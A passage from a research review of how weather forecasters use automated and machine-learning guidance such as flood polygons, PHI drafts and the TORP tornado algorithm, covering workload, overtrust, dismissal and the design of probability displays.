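The automation used a simple threshold, not machine learning. The software drew a white polygon wherever the rainfall ratio reached 1.0 over at least 10 square kilometres. The polygons appeared in the streamflow panel so that forecasters could compare the rainfall and streamflow evidence. In training, the researchers told forecasters to treat the polygons as support, not as a definitive prediction.

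Participants had up to seven minutes to study the situation. Then, without the screen, they answered questions about what had happened, what was happening now and where flooding was likely in the next two hours. They answered many of the questions by clicking on a blank map, and scored higher the closer they clicked to the correct location.

The polygons made almost no difference to these awareness scores, which averaged 0.34 with them and 0.33 without (p = 0.83). Noticing, understanding and anticipating also showed no significant difference when tested separately. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% range of about −0.05 to +0.06 for the difference, or up to about a sixth of the average score in either direction.

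Forecasters looked at the polygons when they were available, and the average number of fixations per panel rose from 123 to 148. Of the four panels, they spent the least time on streamflow when there were no polygons, and more time on it when there were. Across both conditions, they spent the most time on the familiar radar panel, an average of 65 seconds. The streamflow panel came second at 53 seconds, though the difference was not statistically significant, and the other two averaged 43–44 seconds. The radar images also changed more often than the other panels, every two minutes, and movement attracts the eye. Some participants said afterwards that they used the radar to make sense of the products they knew less well.

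Argyle and colleagues also report that the polygons did not significantly change how often people looked from one panel to another. However, their test could not have found a change, because it compared the share of glances between panels averaged over the six pairs of panels. Those shares must add up to 100%, so their average is always one-sixth. The paper's chart shows slightly fewer comparisons between radar and the rainfall ratio when polygons were available, which would be expected if the polygons partly replaced that check.

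Forecasters who spent longer on the rainfall-rarity panel had better awareness scores. The panel may have helped them, or people who understood the situation better may also have known to consult it. Time on the panel and the other factors in the statistical model together accounted for about 28% of the variation in scores. An eye tracker might eventually help a trainer notice that someone is missing something, but the relationship between viewing time and awareness is too weak to judge an individual by.

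The study is sometimes relevant to overtrust because the polygons attracted attention without measurably reducing awareness. But participants had little opportunity to overtrust the polygons, which repeated information from another panel. They had also been told not to depend on them, and they didn't have to issue warnings or keep up with new storms. Forecasters might treat a learned nowcast that predicts where rain will develop quite differently, because they couldn't get that information from another panel.

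### Workload with automated first guesses

The tests of PHI, the experimental warnings that move with the storm, were more like work at a busy warning desk. In the 2016 test, nine forecasters filled in the NASA questionnaire after sessions of 90 minutes to two hours. Each handled one hazard at a time. Software drafted forecasts for severe thunderstorms and lightning, but not for tornadoes.

James and colleagues report an average workload of 46.6 in their summary but 49.9 in their results. Both figures are close to the average for many other kinds of work. Mental demand (65) and effort (63) scored highest. Much of the effort came from having to find the same place on two separate screens, which reflects the test equipment more than automation.

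Average workload was 58 for tornadoes, 44 for severe thunderstorms and 47 for lightning. It is tempting to conclude that automation saved 14 points on severe thunderstorms, but the results for the three replayed cases show why that would be a mistake:

| Replayed case | Severe thunderstorms (software drafts) | Tornadoes (by hand) |
|---|---|---|
| Large supercells with tornadoes, Oklahoma City | 39 | 72 |
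| Merging supercells with tornadoes, Huntsville | 45 | 62 |
| Scattered short-lived storms, Atlanta | 48 | 40 |

In Atlanta, where tornadoes were not a serious threat, the forecasters working by hand had the lighter workload. Workload depended at least partly on how dangerous and numerous the storms were. Each figure in the table comes from only about three people, because one forecaster worked on each hazard in each of three weeks.

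One forecaster said that the automatic outlines "helped save time and thought". Forecasters looked first at the storms with the highest automated probabilities, and in the Atlanta case they scanned the map for storms whose probability had jumped. When the software tracked a storm badly, which happened often with short-lived storms, forecasters had to take over the outline and their workload rose.

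Forecasters responsible for severe thunderstorms issued an average of 21.5 forecasts and updates per session, at 163 seconds each. This took about 58 minutes in total, or between half and two-thirds of the session. They may have sometimes checked the radar on the other screen while doing this, but they had limited time to study storms that they were not already editing.

Later tests found the same problem. James, Ling and colleagues (2018), in *Forecaster's Mental Workload While Issuing Probabilitistic Hazard Information (PHI)*, report average workloads of 53.7 for the 2017 prototype and 58.2 for a second version designed for testing under more operational conditions. As the number of outlines grew, forecasters had less time to examine the radar, went longer between updates and eventually lost track of the situation. They used the automation as a first guess and to decide which storms to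 examine, though it sometimes lagged behind fast-developing storms.

*Forecaster's Mental Workload while Issuing Probabilistic Hazard Information (PHI)* (James and Ling, 2019) reports an average workload score of 47.7 for the second version of the tool in 2018. Forecasters who handled only severe thunderstorms averaged 34.4, those who handled only tornadoes 60.9, and those who handled both 48.3. If each hazard added to the load, the group handling both should have scored highest, so the scenarios must have differed in other ways. Only six forecasters took part, and the tool and the weather had changed since 2017, so the lower average in 2018 doesn't prove that the tool had become easier to use.

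These tests can show how heavy the workload was and what forecasters found difficult, but not how much effort the automation saved, because none of them had forecasters work the same storms without it.

### Towards the guidance or back to the radar?

The PHI tests suggest that forecasters rely more on guidance to choose which storm to look at when their workload is high. They can examine each of a handful of storms on radar, but when there are more, they use the automated probabilities to decide which to examine first. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it makes errors of omission more likely for storms low on the list. The researchers did not count how often forecasters missed such a storm.

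A heavy workload can also discourage overrides. James and colleagues report that forecasters in 2016 hesitated to take over an automated outline because they would then have to maintain it until the forecast ended. A forecaster who leaves a poor outline alone to avoid that work is relying on the software without trusting it. Karstens and colleagues describe a checkbox for handing outlines back to the software that year, so either the two accounts conflict or some forecasters did not know about the checkbox. Forecasters drew more of their own outlines in 2017, perhaps partly because returning control to the software was easier.

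The tendency to return to radar was strongest for tornadoes. Forecasters found these the most demanding hazard but still examined the velocity data closely. This can't be attributed to workload, because they had no software drafts to fall back on and the danger to life was a good reason for extra care. Guidance also doesn't necessarily replace other evidence. In the trial by Flora and colleagues, participants with machine-learning guidance reported looking at more forecast products than those without it, though they all had far more time than a warning forecaster does.

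Busy forecasters probably use guidance to choose a storm, then return to the radar to decide whether to warn on it, as long as they have time. No study has tested this by giving the same forecasters the same guidance under light and heavy workloads. Offices can protect time for radar analysis without changing the guidance. One forecaster in the 2016 test thought he had warned on most of the significant storms, but said he would have rated his performance as nearly perfect if colleagues had taken part of the area and left him with fewer storms.

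## Where overtrust and dismissal have been observed

Researchers have documented dismissal among warning forecasters better than overtrust, partly because forecasters know when they ignore a tool and can explain why. When they follow a wrong probability, they usually believe it at the time, so surveys and interviews will miss much of the overtrust that occurs. To detect it, researchers have to include guidance known to be wrong or compare forecasters' decisions with what the storms did. The trials of TORP, the tornado algorithm, did not do either systematically.

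### The 2021 trial

In spring 2021, Sandmæl and colleagues tested TORP together with the New Mesocyclone Detection Algorithm (NMDA), which finds and tracks rotating storm cores using fixed rules rather than machine learning. Sixteen Weather Service forecasters and two Air Force trainers took part online, six each week for three weeks. The Weather Service forecasters had issued warnings for 2 to 29 years, with a median of 9.5. The organisers chose them mainly for their written reasons for wanting to take part, so the group probably included more enthusiasts than a typical office.

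Participants worked in pairs, with a facilitator who encouraged them to discuss what they saw. Apart from practice sessions, the trial used six replayed cases and three live ones, ranging from isolated supercells to long lines of storms. The pairs sometimes simulated a warning desk and sometimes explored one of the tools. The researchers wanted feedback for improving the tools, so they did not include a group without them. The results can therefore show how forecasters used the tools but not whether they relied on them too much.

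Forecasters used both tools mainly to choose which storm to examine and to support a warning they were already considering. All 18 rated TORP's tornado detection as good or very good, and 17 said it increased their confidence in warning situations. In 71% of the answers they gave after each case, forecasters said TORP had helped them warn earlier. They explained that with TORP they no longer needed to wait for one more radar scan. Not waiting saves valuable minutes, but another scan would provide new evidence, while TORP mostly reanalyses the scan the forecaster already has.

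Eight of the 18 said the NMDA had made them consider warning on a storm they would otherwise not have noticed. It helped less with isolated supercells, where the radar images were already enough to decide on a warning. Most said they would not necessarily issue a warning based on the NMDA alone.

### What forecasters set aside

The trial's strongest evidence of disuse concerns the old Tornado Detection Algorithm. Five of the 18 participants had never used it, and nine of the other 13 said they never or rarely did. Some called it "terrible" or "useless". As with the old mesocyclone algorithm, avoiding it was mostly sound judgement rather than dismissal. Some forecasters also cited advice from experienced colleagues or instructors, but that advice apparently did not put the volunteers off the replacement, TORP, which all 18 said they would use.

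Forecasters also discounted many of TORP's detections. Radar echoes from the ground and errors in the velocity data produced false detections, typically with probabilities of 0–20%, and forecasters recognised these from experience. During the second week the researchers added a slider that hid detections below a chosen probability, and most participants in the third week found it sufficient. Detections caused by large hail are more troublesome because they can have high probabilities.

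Forecasters in later tests described similar overrides in blog posts. In *TORP and Wind Farms*, a forecaster posting as Stormy Surge traced a 38% detection outside any storm to a wind farm, recognising its blocky pattern. Another, posting as Wx Warlock, saw a weak circulation that TORP put at about 25% and ProbSevere's tornado model at 58%. The forecaster had found little of concern on the radar and took TORP's lower figure as a reason to disregard ProbSevere. The post does not report whether a tornado followed, so this could have been a correct override or a dismissal.

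TORP can also fail by not showing an icon. *The Tornado Probability Algorithm* reports that 92% of storm samples with a tornado in progress pass the wind-shear threshold at which TORP examines a spot. The other 8% would get no icon unless someone lowered the threshold. Wx Warlock was concerned to see no icon on a hook-shaped storm about 150 km from the radar. If a forecaster failed to notice such a storm, they would not know to post about it.

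### Signs of deference

One participant in the 2021 trial missed a weak tornado in a line of storms, then saw that TORP had given it a relatively high probability. When TORP gave a new circulation a probability in the same range, 40–45%, the forecaster issued a warning 10–12 minutes before a tornado formed. Another participant warned on a storm that they "would otherwise never have thought to warn on", and a tornado report soon followed.

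Sandmæl and colleagues rightly present these two cases as successes. But the first forecaster had based a warning threshold on one tornado, and the second had relied on TORP when the radar images alone did not seem to justify a warning. The same behaviour would produce a false alarm in another storm. The paper does not report how many warnings prompted by TORP failed.

Some participants were comfortable using TORP as the main basis for a tornado warning in certain situations, though many stressed that it would not make decisions for them. Some also felt more confident when TORP and the NMDA marked the same place, because they thought bad velocity data were then unlikely to be the cause. This confidence was only partly justified, because both tools start from the same measure of wind shear and the same bad data can cause errors in both. The NMDA does, however, check for rotation at several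 heights, which TORP did not do in the trial.

Forecasters at a May 2024 testbed blogged about some of their decisions as they made them. One, posting as dryadiabat on the same page as Mr. Peanut's *AzShear/DivShear and TORP handling a cycling supercell* (2024), issued a tornado warning after TORP suddenly jumped to 88% on data from one radar. A second radar showed a much less worrying wind pattern and a lower TORP value. "I might've held off without TORP but we'll see what happens," the forecaster wrote, without recording the outcome. The same forecaster did not always follow TORP, having rejected a 37% detection in another case because the velocity data behind it were noisy.

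A forecaster posting as Bill Lumbergh issued a warning on 7 May after TORP reached 57% and the rotation began to organise on radar. The storm then fell apart. Nobody had confirmed a tornado, but Lumbergh later issued another warning farther along the storm's path, partly because TORP remained high on data from one of the radars. The storm had also turned right and might have been about to merge with another storm. In another post on NSSL's blog, Lumbergh reported that TORP values above 70% had "pushed" them to issue warnings. Even when these were false alarms, the rotation usually became strong enough within a scan or two that Lumbergh would probably have issued a warning anyway.

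Lumbergh found it harder to look for damaging wind and hail because the new products kept drawing attention to tornadoes. Lumbergh also spent less time on the radar data that show the size and shape of particles in the storm, but suggested this might be because there was one screen instead of the usual three.

These posts are the most direct evidence of possible overtrust at the warning desk, but they are anecdotes from people whom researchers had asked to try the tools. Participants were also freer to experiment than they would be at work, because testbed warnings do not reach the public.

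### TORP in working offices

Calhoun, Satrio and colleagues (2025), in *Creation and Use of Automated Storm-Based Probabilistic Hazard Information*, review the use of TORP in real weather at selected Weather Service offices. Forecasters there received fully automated PHI, with tornado probabilities from TORP and general severe-weather probabilities from ProbSevere. This technical report comes from NOAA, the Weather Service's parent agency, and the product's developers wrote it, so it is not an independent inquiry.

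The service was still experimental in September 2025. One server could run TORP for only ten radars, so the team moved the tornado coverage each day to the area at greatest risk. The Radar Operations Center's *Radar Product Improvement* does not include TORP or the NMDA in its list of near-term projects for the national radar software. The list gives no sign that either will soon become standard, though they may not have been dropped.

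In several cases forecasters seem to have used the guidance well. At one office, a rising TORP signal led forecasters to re-examine a storm that already had a severe thunderstorm warning. They saw the rotation tightening on radar and issued a tornado warning. A forecaster elsewhere found that false detections in the hills of north-west Arkansas "were easy to resolve". Other forecasters complained that tornado areas disappeared and came back, which Calhoun and colleagues say undermined trust. One forecaster liked the probabilities to be slightly too high, "but not too hot where you discard it as being overdone". The probabilities were too high at every level, so there is a real risk that forecasters will start to dismiss them.

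Calhoun and colleagues also note that forecasters' probabilities for the same storm vary much less now that they are given automated probabilities than they did in early experiments without them. The forecasters may have become more accurate, or they may all be staying close to the automated probability. The report recommends using the guidance as a statistical "anchor" but warns of the risk of automation bias. It does not measure how often forecasters followed the guidance when it was wrong.

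Almost nothing is known about how forecasters handle TORP in the West, where it performs worst. The offices in the review were in the Weather Service's Southern, Eastern and Central Regions, and the Western Region had yet to join. In the 2021 trial, only six of the 18 participants worked on the replayed case from Pocatello, Idaho.

### One night in North Dakota

The review covers the night of 27–28 June 2025 in enough detail to compare the guidance with the office's warnings. Several supercells crossed North Dakota that night and produced tornadoes. The times below are in UTC.

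| Rotating storm | Tornado probability | Tornado warning | Tornado report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First storm | 50% at 00:22, later peaking at about 70% | 00:38 | 00:41 |
| Second storm | 45% at 03:16, 83% at 03:18 | 03:25 | 03:25 |
| Second storm, new circulation | 38% at 03:32, 92% at 03:36 | 03:44 | 03:44 |
| Storm in Emmons County | 30% at 02:42, 76% at 03:01 | 03:04 | 03:14 |

The guidance had reached 83% for the second storm seven minutes before the office issued a warning. The forecasters may have dismissed it. Only 45% of that night's forecasts at the 80% threshold were followed by a tornado report, but even a 45% chance is enough for a warning if a miss does nine times as much harm as a false alarm. However, a forecaster watching several dangerous storms can easily need seven minutes to notice a number, check the radar and draw a polygon. The review records that the office afterwards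 found the guidance particularly helpful for warning decisions, but not when anyone saw the 83%.

Forecasters reported after the event that side-lobe contamination, in which the radar picks up stray echoes from outside its main beam, had affected the tornado probabilities for the Emmons County storm. The warning for that storm had ten minutes of lead time and looks like the best decision of the four. But if the office relied on TORP, it may have issued a correct warning partly because of bad data. Scoring only the outcome would count this as a case where forecasters were right to follow TORP.

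### What the lack of evidence means

None of these sources gives a rate of overtrust, so the rate could be low or high. Nobody in the 2021 trial checked forecasters' decisions for undue deference. Even if observers had checked one decision by each of the 18 forecasters and found none, the true rate could still have been as high as about 15%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no cases among 18. Nobody made such a check in the WoFS trial either. The researchers there thought that some volunteers might have overtrusted the machine learning, but they could not test this.

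The evidence on dismissal has a similar gap. Forecasters clearly ignored the old algorithms, but showing that this was a mistake would require cases in which the algorithm was right and they had reason to heed it. An official inquiry into a missed warning could supply such a case if it recorded which guidance the forecaster had open and when.

### Pittsburgh, 2024 and 2026

The clearest account of forecasters dismissing guidance and later having second thoughts comes from the Weather Service office in Pittsburgh. They were working with an outlook days ahead, not a nowcast, so they had far more time than they would at a warning desk. In May 2024 an AI model called Nadocast gave a 3–5% chance of tornadoes south-west of the city in two days' time. Matthew Kramar, the office's science and operations officer, told Public Source that this was hundreds of times the average, and that the chance seemed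 to rise as the day approached. He and his colleagues examined the underlying weather data, saw nothing worrying and thought the prediction must be "out to lunch".

Three tornadoes followed on 11 May, and six more on 17 May after the model had again shown a small chance. Kramar thinks in hindsight that the Weather Service probably should have issued some kind of alert.

On 29 April 2026 the atmosphere looked "eerily similar". The office had six people on duty, compared with the usual two on a quiet day. The air turned out a couple of degrees cooler than predicted, and no tornadoes formed.

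Neither result shows whether the office made the right decision. If the chance was again about 5%, 19 out of 20 such days would pass without a tornado, and the extra staff could still be worth having. The tornadoes of 2024 also don't prove that the forecasters should have trusted Nadocast. Two hits would be remarkable if the model had given only two such forecasts, but with 40 forecasts, two hits is what a 5% chance would predict. To judge whether the office had dismissed good guidance, someone would need to count the days when the model showed a small chance and nothing happened, which are also the days people are least likely to remember.

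The two missed events changed how the office uses AI. Kramar now finishes his own analysis before checking whether the AI agrees, and if it doesn't, he asks himself why. He also looks for ways the threatening forecast could go wrong. This routine is sensible, but a few more quiet days with six people on duty could lead the office to give the model less weight again, even if its probabilities were accurate. Opinions could change even faster at a warning desk. The forecaster in the 2021 trial adopted a new threshold after one missed tornado.

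### Evidence from the military

Military researchers have tested for overtrust directly by giving people advice that was sometimes wrong. In the aircraft-identification experiment by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets' trust in an algorithm's advice was better calibrated than that of members of the public. The researchers had thought that officers might rely too heavily on automation, because they must act quickly in combat and may not know its limits, or that their training might make them more careful. The results support the second possibility, though the researchers acknowledge that they can't prove training was the reason.

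Forecasters, like cadets, train for decisions with serious consequences, so studies of the public may exaggerate how easily forecasters would follow bad guidance. The cadets' rates probably don't carry over to forecasters, however. The cadets were students on an introductory course, not experienced specialists, and 236 of the 529 invited completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit. The survey took a median of 12 minutes, with no real aircraft or lives at stake.

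Kahn and colleagues give an example of trained people dismissing a machine's output under real pressure. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A single disaster can't show how common such errors are, but it shows that time pressure doesn't always lead experts to accept what a machine tells them.

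In 2016, Lyell and Coiera reported, in work cited by Kahn and colleagues, that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. TORP often makes obvious mistakes, so forecasters get regular practice in doubting it. The version sent to offices in 2025 filtered out most detections that had never reached 30%, along with many from wind farms and ground echoes, but side-lobe errors with high probabilities remained. Forecasters using this version therefore see fewer easily recognised mistakes. If the 2016 finding applies to them, overtrust could become more common as guidance improves, and their caution with TORP would be a poor guide to how they would treat a nowcast that had been right all season.

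## How to show probabilities to warning forecasters

A forecaster who sees "40%" beside a storm needs to know which event it refers to. It could be hail somewhere along the storm's path, within a few kilometres of a town, or in the town itself, and these probabilities can differ several-fold for the same storm. Designers also have to choose whether to show a number or a colour, the latest value or its trend, and one forecast or a summary of many. They must decide whether the guidance is always on the screen, and whether it goes over the radar image or beside it.

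Most of the evidence on these choices comes from physics-based ensembles, simple statistical guidance and a flood model rather than from deep-learning rain nowcasts.

### A storm or a place

A storm-based probability is the chance that a particular storm will produce the hazard anywhere. A map-based probability is the chance that the hazard will occur at a given point or within a set distance of it. ProbSevere gives storm-based probabilities, and so does WoFS-ML-Severe, the machine-learning guidance in the 2022 outlook trial.

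Suppose a storm has a 40% chance of producing severe hail, and that any hail would cover a fifth of the storm's projected track. If all parts of the track are equally likely to be hit, the chance of hail at any one point on it is:

0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08, or 8%

The difference can change a decision. When a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a warning needs a probability of at least 10%. The storm, at 40%, is far above that, but each farm on its track, at 8%, is just below it. The forecaster has to judge the harms of a miss and a false alarm for whatever the probability describes, either the whole storm or a single place. An office weighing a missed storm against a needless warning should use the 40%, whereas a school on the track deciding whether to bring pupils indoors should use the 8% and the harms of a miss and a false alarm at the school.

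The average probability at a point also depends on the size of the outline. If a designer doubles the outline's area by adding ground where no hail will fall, the storm's probability stays at 40% but the average at a point halves to 4%. WoFS-ML-Severe draws large outlines because each one covers everywhere the ensemble's forecasts place a storm over 30 minutes.

In the 2022 survey, some participants were unsure how to interpret the storm-based probabilities. Others found the outlines too large at times, or asked how they compared in size with the other probabilities on the same website. They worried that large outlines would make the guidance unsuitable for warnings. Flora and colleagues do not report how many people had these difficulties.

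Despite the confusion, the professional forecasters turned storm-based probabilities into reliable outlook maps. But they had about an hour to draw each version, and a report within 39 km of a point counted as a hit. A warning forecaster would have to make a similar conversion in minutes, for a much smaller area. Flora and colleagues plan to offer a smaller "focused" outline and suggest studying how forecasters use both kinds of probability as a warning decision approaches.

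Map-based probabilities are also easy to misread because a point can have a low probability even when every forecast in the ensemble contains the storm (Skinner, Wilson and colleagues, 2023, *Interpreting Warn-on-Forecast System Guidance, Part I*). If all 18 WoFS forecasts predict a rotating storm but only three put the rotation over a particular grid square, that square gets a probability of 3/18, or 17%.

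In each forecast, WoFS gives every square the highest value found within a set distance, to allow for small errors in position. It then counts the forecasts that exceed the threshold in that square. Its maps use distances of 4.5, 7.5 and 13.5 km, which roughly suit the size of a warning, while ensembles for the next day often use 40 km. A longer distance raises the probability without any change in the weather, so a 60% chance within 40 km may be less of a threat to a town than a 30% chance within 4.5 km.

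### The highest value or the average

An experiment with FLASH, a set of US flash-flood tools, shows how much a small display choice can change people's judgements. FLASH feeds radar rainfall into a model of how water runs off the land, and involves no machine learning. For each square kilometre it shows a return period, the average number of years between floods of the predicted size, on a colour scale from green through yellow and red to purple.

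Each pixel on the national map had to represent at least 112 of these squares, and the website showed the highest value among them. Forecasters at a 2013 testbed complained that their flash-flood forecasts were false alarms more often than usual, and they blamed the practice of showing the highest value.

*Effects of Display Design on Signal Detection in Flash Flood Forecasting* (Argyle, Gourley and colleagues, 2016) compared the original map with one that showed the average instead. The 30 participants were students and postdoctoral researchers with more than a year's experience in meteorology, not working forecasters. Half saw each version. All of them judged 40 real floods, first on the national map and then on a close-up that was the same for both groups. They had to decide whether each flood would cause severe property damage, which the researchers set at $500,000. Half the floods had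 caused damage that severe.

| | Map of highest values | Map of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Severe floods judged severe | 81% | 57% |
| Lesser floods judged severe | 50% | 25% |
| Severe floods judged correctly on both the national map and the close-up | 52% | 33% |
| Lesser floods judged correctly on both | 46% | 68% |

The two groups were about equally good at telling severe floods from lesser ones. On a scale where guessing scores zero, the group shown the highest values scored 0.93 and the group shown the averages scored 1.00 (p = 0.37). The map of highest values mainly made people more willing to call any flood severe.

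Argyle and colleagues recommend showing the highest values for flash floods, because people can die when a flood is missed. The case for this depends on how common severe floods are. If only ten of every 100 floods were severe and the same rates held, using the map of highest values would catch about 2.4 more severe floods and add 22.5 false alarms. Even if a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm would be almost the same with either map.

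The amount of colour on the map also seems to have influenced people. The researchers told participants to judge only the area inside a white box, but many maps had coloured areas outside it. According to the equation Argyle and colleagues fitted to the answers, people using the map of averages correctly judged 87% of the lesser floods when the coloured area was small, but only 7% when it was large. For severe floods, a large area raised the figure from 48% to 68%. People apparently took widespread colour as a sign of severe damage. The researchers added this factor after their main analysis and had unequal numbers of the two kinds of map, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

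Property damage is also an awkward way to test a flood display, because it depends on what property is in the flood's path. Some participants asked whether the area had any sizeable cities. Professionals who know their own area might rely less on the colours.

### Numbers, colours and trends

Colour lets a forecaster scan a whole map quickly, while a number is easier to compare with a threshold. WoFS-ML-Severe used both, shading each outline and printing the probability on it, rounded to the nearest 5%. Some participants in 2022 disliked its single-colour scale. The paper doesn't give their reasons, but neighbouring shades of one colour can be hard to tell apart.

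Colour can also lead forecasters to mistake probability for intensity. They are used to radar images in which the most vivid colours mark the heaviest rain or hail. On a probability map, a 90% chance of one-inch hail would stand out far more than a 20% chance of three-inch hail, although the second storm might be more dangerous. Karstens and colleagues list this confusion as a subject for further research. Participants in the 2022 trial asked for a forecast of the largest hail or strongest wind alongside the probability, which would show intensity separately.

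A single value also doesn't show whether the probability is rising or falling. A storm at 50% needs more urgent attention if it was at 20% ten minutes ago than if it was at 80%. In the PHI prototype, forecasters could click on a storm to see its history. But a trend can also draw attention to noise, as happened to the forecaster who kept changing a tornado probability from one radar scan to the next. Nobody in the PHI tests compared decisions made with and without the trend, so it is only a reasonable guess that showing it helps.

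The wording of a probability also matters. In 2016, PHI forecasters had to enter a probability curve and a separate confidence label, from low to high, and they struggled to keep the two consistent. The researchers merged them in 2017 under the name "forecast confidence". That year, six emergency managers rated the importance of each part of a forecast, and confidence came third and probability fifth or sixth. Karstens and colleagues take this as a sign that the new wording worked, but the evidence is weak because six people's ratings don't show whether they understood the number.

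### One forecast, many forecasts or a summary

An ensemble such as WoFS, or a generative nowcast that produces several samples, gives the designer more maps than a busy forecaster can look at. Suppose that at one place 15 of 18 forecasts predict 20 mm of rain, two predict 70 mm and one predicts 120 mm. A display could summarise them in several ways:

| Summary | Value | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
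| Average | 31 mm | No forecast predicts this amount |
| Chance of more than 50 mm | 17% | How far above 50 mm the rain might go |
| 90th percentile, the most that at least a tenth of the forecasts predict | 70 mm | The single most extreme forecast |
| Maximum | 120 mm | Only one forecast predicts it |

The maximum is especially misleading on a map. Each point shows the worst forecast for that point, so the map combines storms from different forecasts into a pattern that no single forecast predicts. Skinner and colleagues warn that the maximum can exaggerate the area and severity of storms, and suggest the 90th percentile as a more moderate worst case.

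Even meteorologists sometimes misread these summaries. In a 2017 testbed survey, 62 meteorologists answered questions about displays from an early version of WoFS. Most answers were right, but on some questions up to 40% of participants were wrong, and both forecasters and researchers made mistakes. Some inferred particular rainfall totals from a map that showed only the chance of exceeding a threshold. Others thought a percentile combined the values from several forecasts, when it is a position in the ranking of those values. Participants recognised growing disagreement among the forecasts more often for rainfall than for a measure of storm rotation, perhaps because rainfall is more familiar. *Meteorologists' interpretations of storm-scale ensemble-based forecast guidance* (2019) also reports that participants tended to focus on the worst case.

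These errors could affect real flash-flood work. The Weather Prediction Center's Metwatch desk, which watches for flash floods across the country, tried out WoFS in 2019 and 2020 (Heinselman, Orrison and colleagues, 2023).

One possible remedy is to draw probability contours over a single forecast, so that forecasters can see both the risk and a storm they recognise. For *Recommendations for Developing Useful and Usable Convection-Allowing Model Ensemble Information* (2020), Demuth, Morss and colleagues showed a mock-up of such a map to 31 forecasters from 12 Weather Service offices in 2017. They discussed it and five other types of map in interviews about forecasting hazards up to a day ahead. Most of the forecasters liked it, and several said that the underlying forecast gave them more confidence in the probabilities or helped them notice a risk outside the main area.

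Others found that the display of one forecast under contours had "too much going on", or thought that showing only one forecast defeated the purpose of an ensemble. One suspected that the forecast shown would strongly sway forecasters. This is a serious objection for a realistic rain nowcast, because one sharp sample can already look more certain than it is. Some forecasters wanted to flip through all the forecasts under the same contours, which would reduce the problem but take time.

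Most of the interviewed forecasters also liked a map showing the average time at which a hazard would begin. They thought it would help them set the start of a warning, arrange staff and answer the public's most common question. But an average time can be as misleading as average rain. If half the forecasts bring the storm at 2 pm and half at 6 pm, the map shows 4 pm, although no forecast has the storm arriving then. Forecasters noticed other faults, such as an early storm hiding a later one at the same place. Demuth and colleagues point out that the average might come from only one or two forecasts. For a similar map of how long the hazard lasts, they suggest showing the probability as well, which would also help here.

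Forecasters in the interviews saw paper mock-ups and made no forecasts, so the interviews can show what they wanted but not what would improve their decisions. Many of their requests were for control over the rainfall threshold, the period and the distance around each point. Each extra choice makes the display more useful for an unusual storm, but also makes it more likely that two colleagues will compare probabilities that mean different things.

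A good display can't correct a poor ensemble. Novak, Bright and Brennan (2008) surveyed Weather Service forecast managers and found that barriers to using uncertainty guidance included biases, ensembles whose forecasts were too alike, and limited access to data.

### Choosing the threshold for a polygon

Forecasters who understand a probability still have to turn it into a warning with a boundary. In the simulated 2016 PHI test, forecasters had to choose a probability threshold for each warning, and the software drew the polygon around the area where the forecast probability exceeded that threshold.

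The thresholds forecasters chose varied widely for both tornadoes and severe thunderstorms, and the median fell over the week. Forecasters may have been applying thresholds inconsistently, but some of the variation could have been sensible, since participants often said that a lower threshold might be right on the day of a major outbreak. Karstens and colleagues could not separate differences between forecasters from differences between storms.

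The effect on the polygons was a clearer problem. In one example, the forecast probability rose above 80% only between 25 and 50 minutes ahead. A threshold of 80% therefore produced a small polygon well ahead of the storm, which took effect several minutes after the forecaster issued it. If that storm were moving at 60 km/h, the polygon would begin about 25 km ahead of it and leave out everyone closer to the storm. A threshold of 40% gave a polygon almost as large as the whole swath. The researchers saw that high thresholds made warnings more likely to miss severe weather, particularly when forecasters did not update them often.

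The edges were also less meaningful than they looked. The software spread each probability over the map with a bell-shaped curve, highest in the middle of the storm and lower towards the sides, but hail often falls away from the middle. For one storm in May 2016, Karstens and colleagues put a separate hail area inside the storm's outline, which raised the probabilities along the southern flank and lowered them around the edges. A forecaster using a 30% threshold would have got a different polygon from each method, even though the underlying forecast was the same.

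The researchers dropped the threshold task in 2017. The software then drew the polygon around the entire swath, down to a probability of about zero, and the probabilities inside it showed only where the forecaster was more or less confident. This gave long lead times but put more people under each warning. The researchers did not compare the two methods on the same storms, and in 2018 they were still unsure how best to turn probabilities into a warning.

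### Where and when the guidance appears

Guidance that is always visible can alert a forecaster to a neglected storm, but it can also cover part of the radar image and may influence the forecaster's first judgement. Guidance that appears only on request avoids both problems, but a forecaster who doesn't suspect a threat won't ask for it. Several tools use a compromise. The PHI prototype always showed an outline and a short label on every storm, with the rest available after a click, while the slider added to TORP hid low probabilities.

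The eye-tracking study of automated flood polygons can't settle this choice, because it had no condition in which the polygons were always visible. Argyle and colleagues let forecasters switch the polygons on and off, and each polygon appeared only at the time step it applied to, so forecasters in the sessions with automation didn't always have polygons in view.

In the same study, the designers put the polygons over streamflow because the colours of the rainfall ratio, from which the polygons were derived, already showed the same areas. When TORP's icons lie over the velocity image, a forecaster can quickly spot bad data behind a detection, but agreement between icon and image adds little evidence because both come from the same radar. An outline over the radar image with the details beside it would probably suit most storms, since forecasters in the PHI tests found it tiring to locate the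 same storm on two separate screens.

### Design rules

The evidence gives reasonable support to four rules, though most of it comes from small simulations or from people who were not issuing warnings:

- State what the probability refers to: the hazard, the period, and either the storm or the distance around a point. Meteorologists have repeatedly misread these details, although researchers have yet to show that better labels prevent the errors.
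- Choose between highest values and averages according to how common the hazard is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The FLASH experiment supports this, but with students and postdoctoral researchers.
- Do not present an ensemble's maximum as the expected outcome. This follows from how designers calculate it, and the 2017 survey suggests that people already focus too much on the worst case.
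- Do not let a probability threshold alone decide where a warning begins. High thresholds in the 2016 PHI test could leave out places close to the storm.

Other rules are plausible but untested as aids to warning decisions:

- Show the recent trend beside the current value.
- Keep the expected size or strength of the hazard separate from its probability.
- Let forecasters see several forecasts or nowcast samples, never just one, beneath the probability contours.
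- Keep a simple outline over the radar at all times, hide very low probabilities by default, and leave the details for a click.

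## Do explanations help forecasters judge opaque guidance?

A forecaster can understand what a probability refers to and still not know why the model produced it. Explainable AI is a set of methods for showing which inputs affected a model's output. These methods are meant to help a forecaster disregard, for example, a 60% tornado probability that depends on bad velocity data. EGU's *Building Trust in Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Science*, the outline of a session at a 2026 geoscience conference, presents them as a way to examine and validate opaque models.

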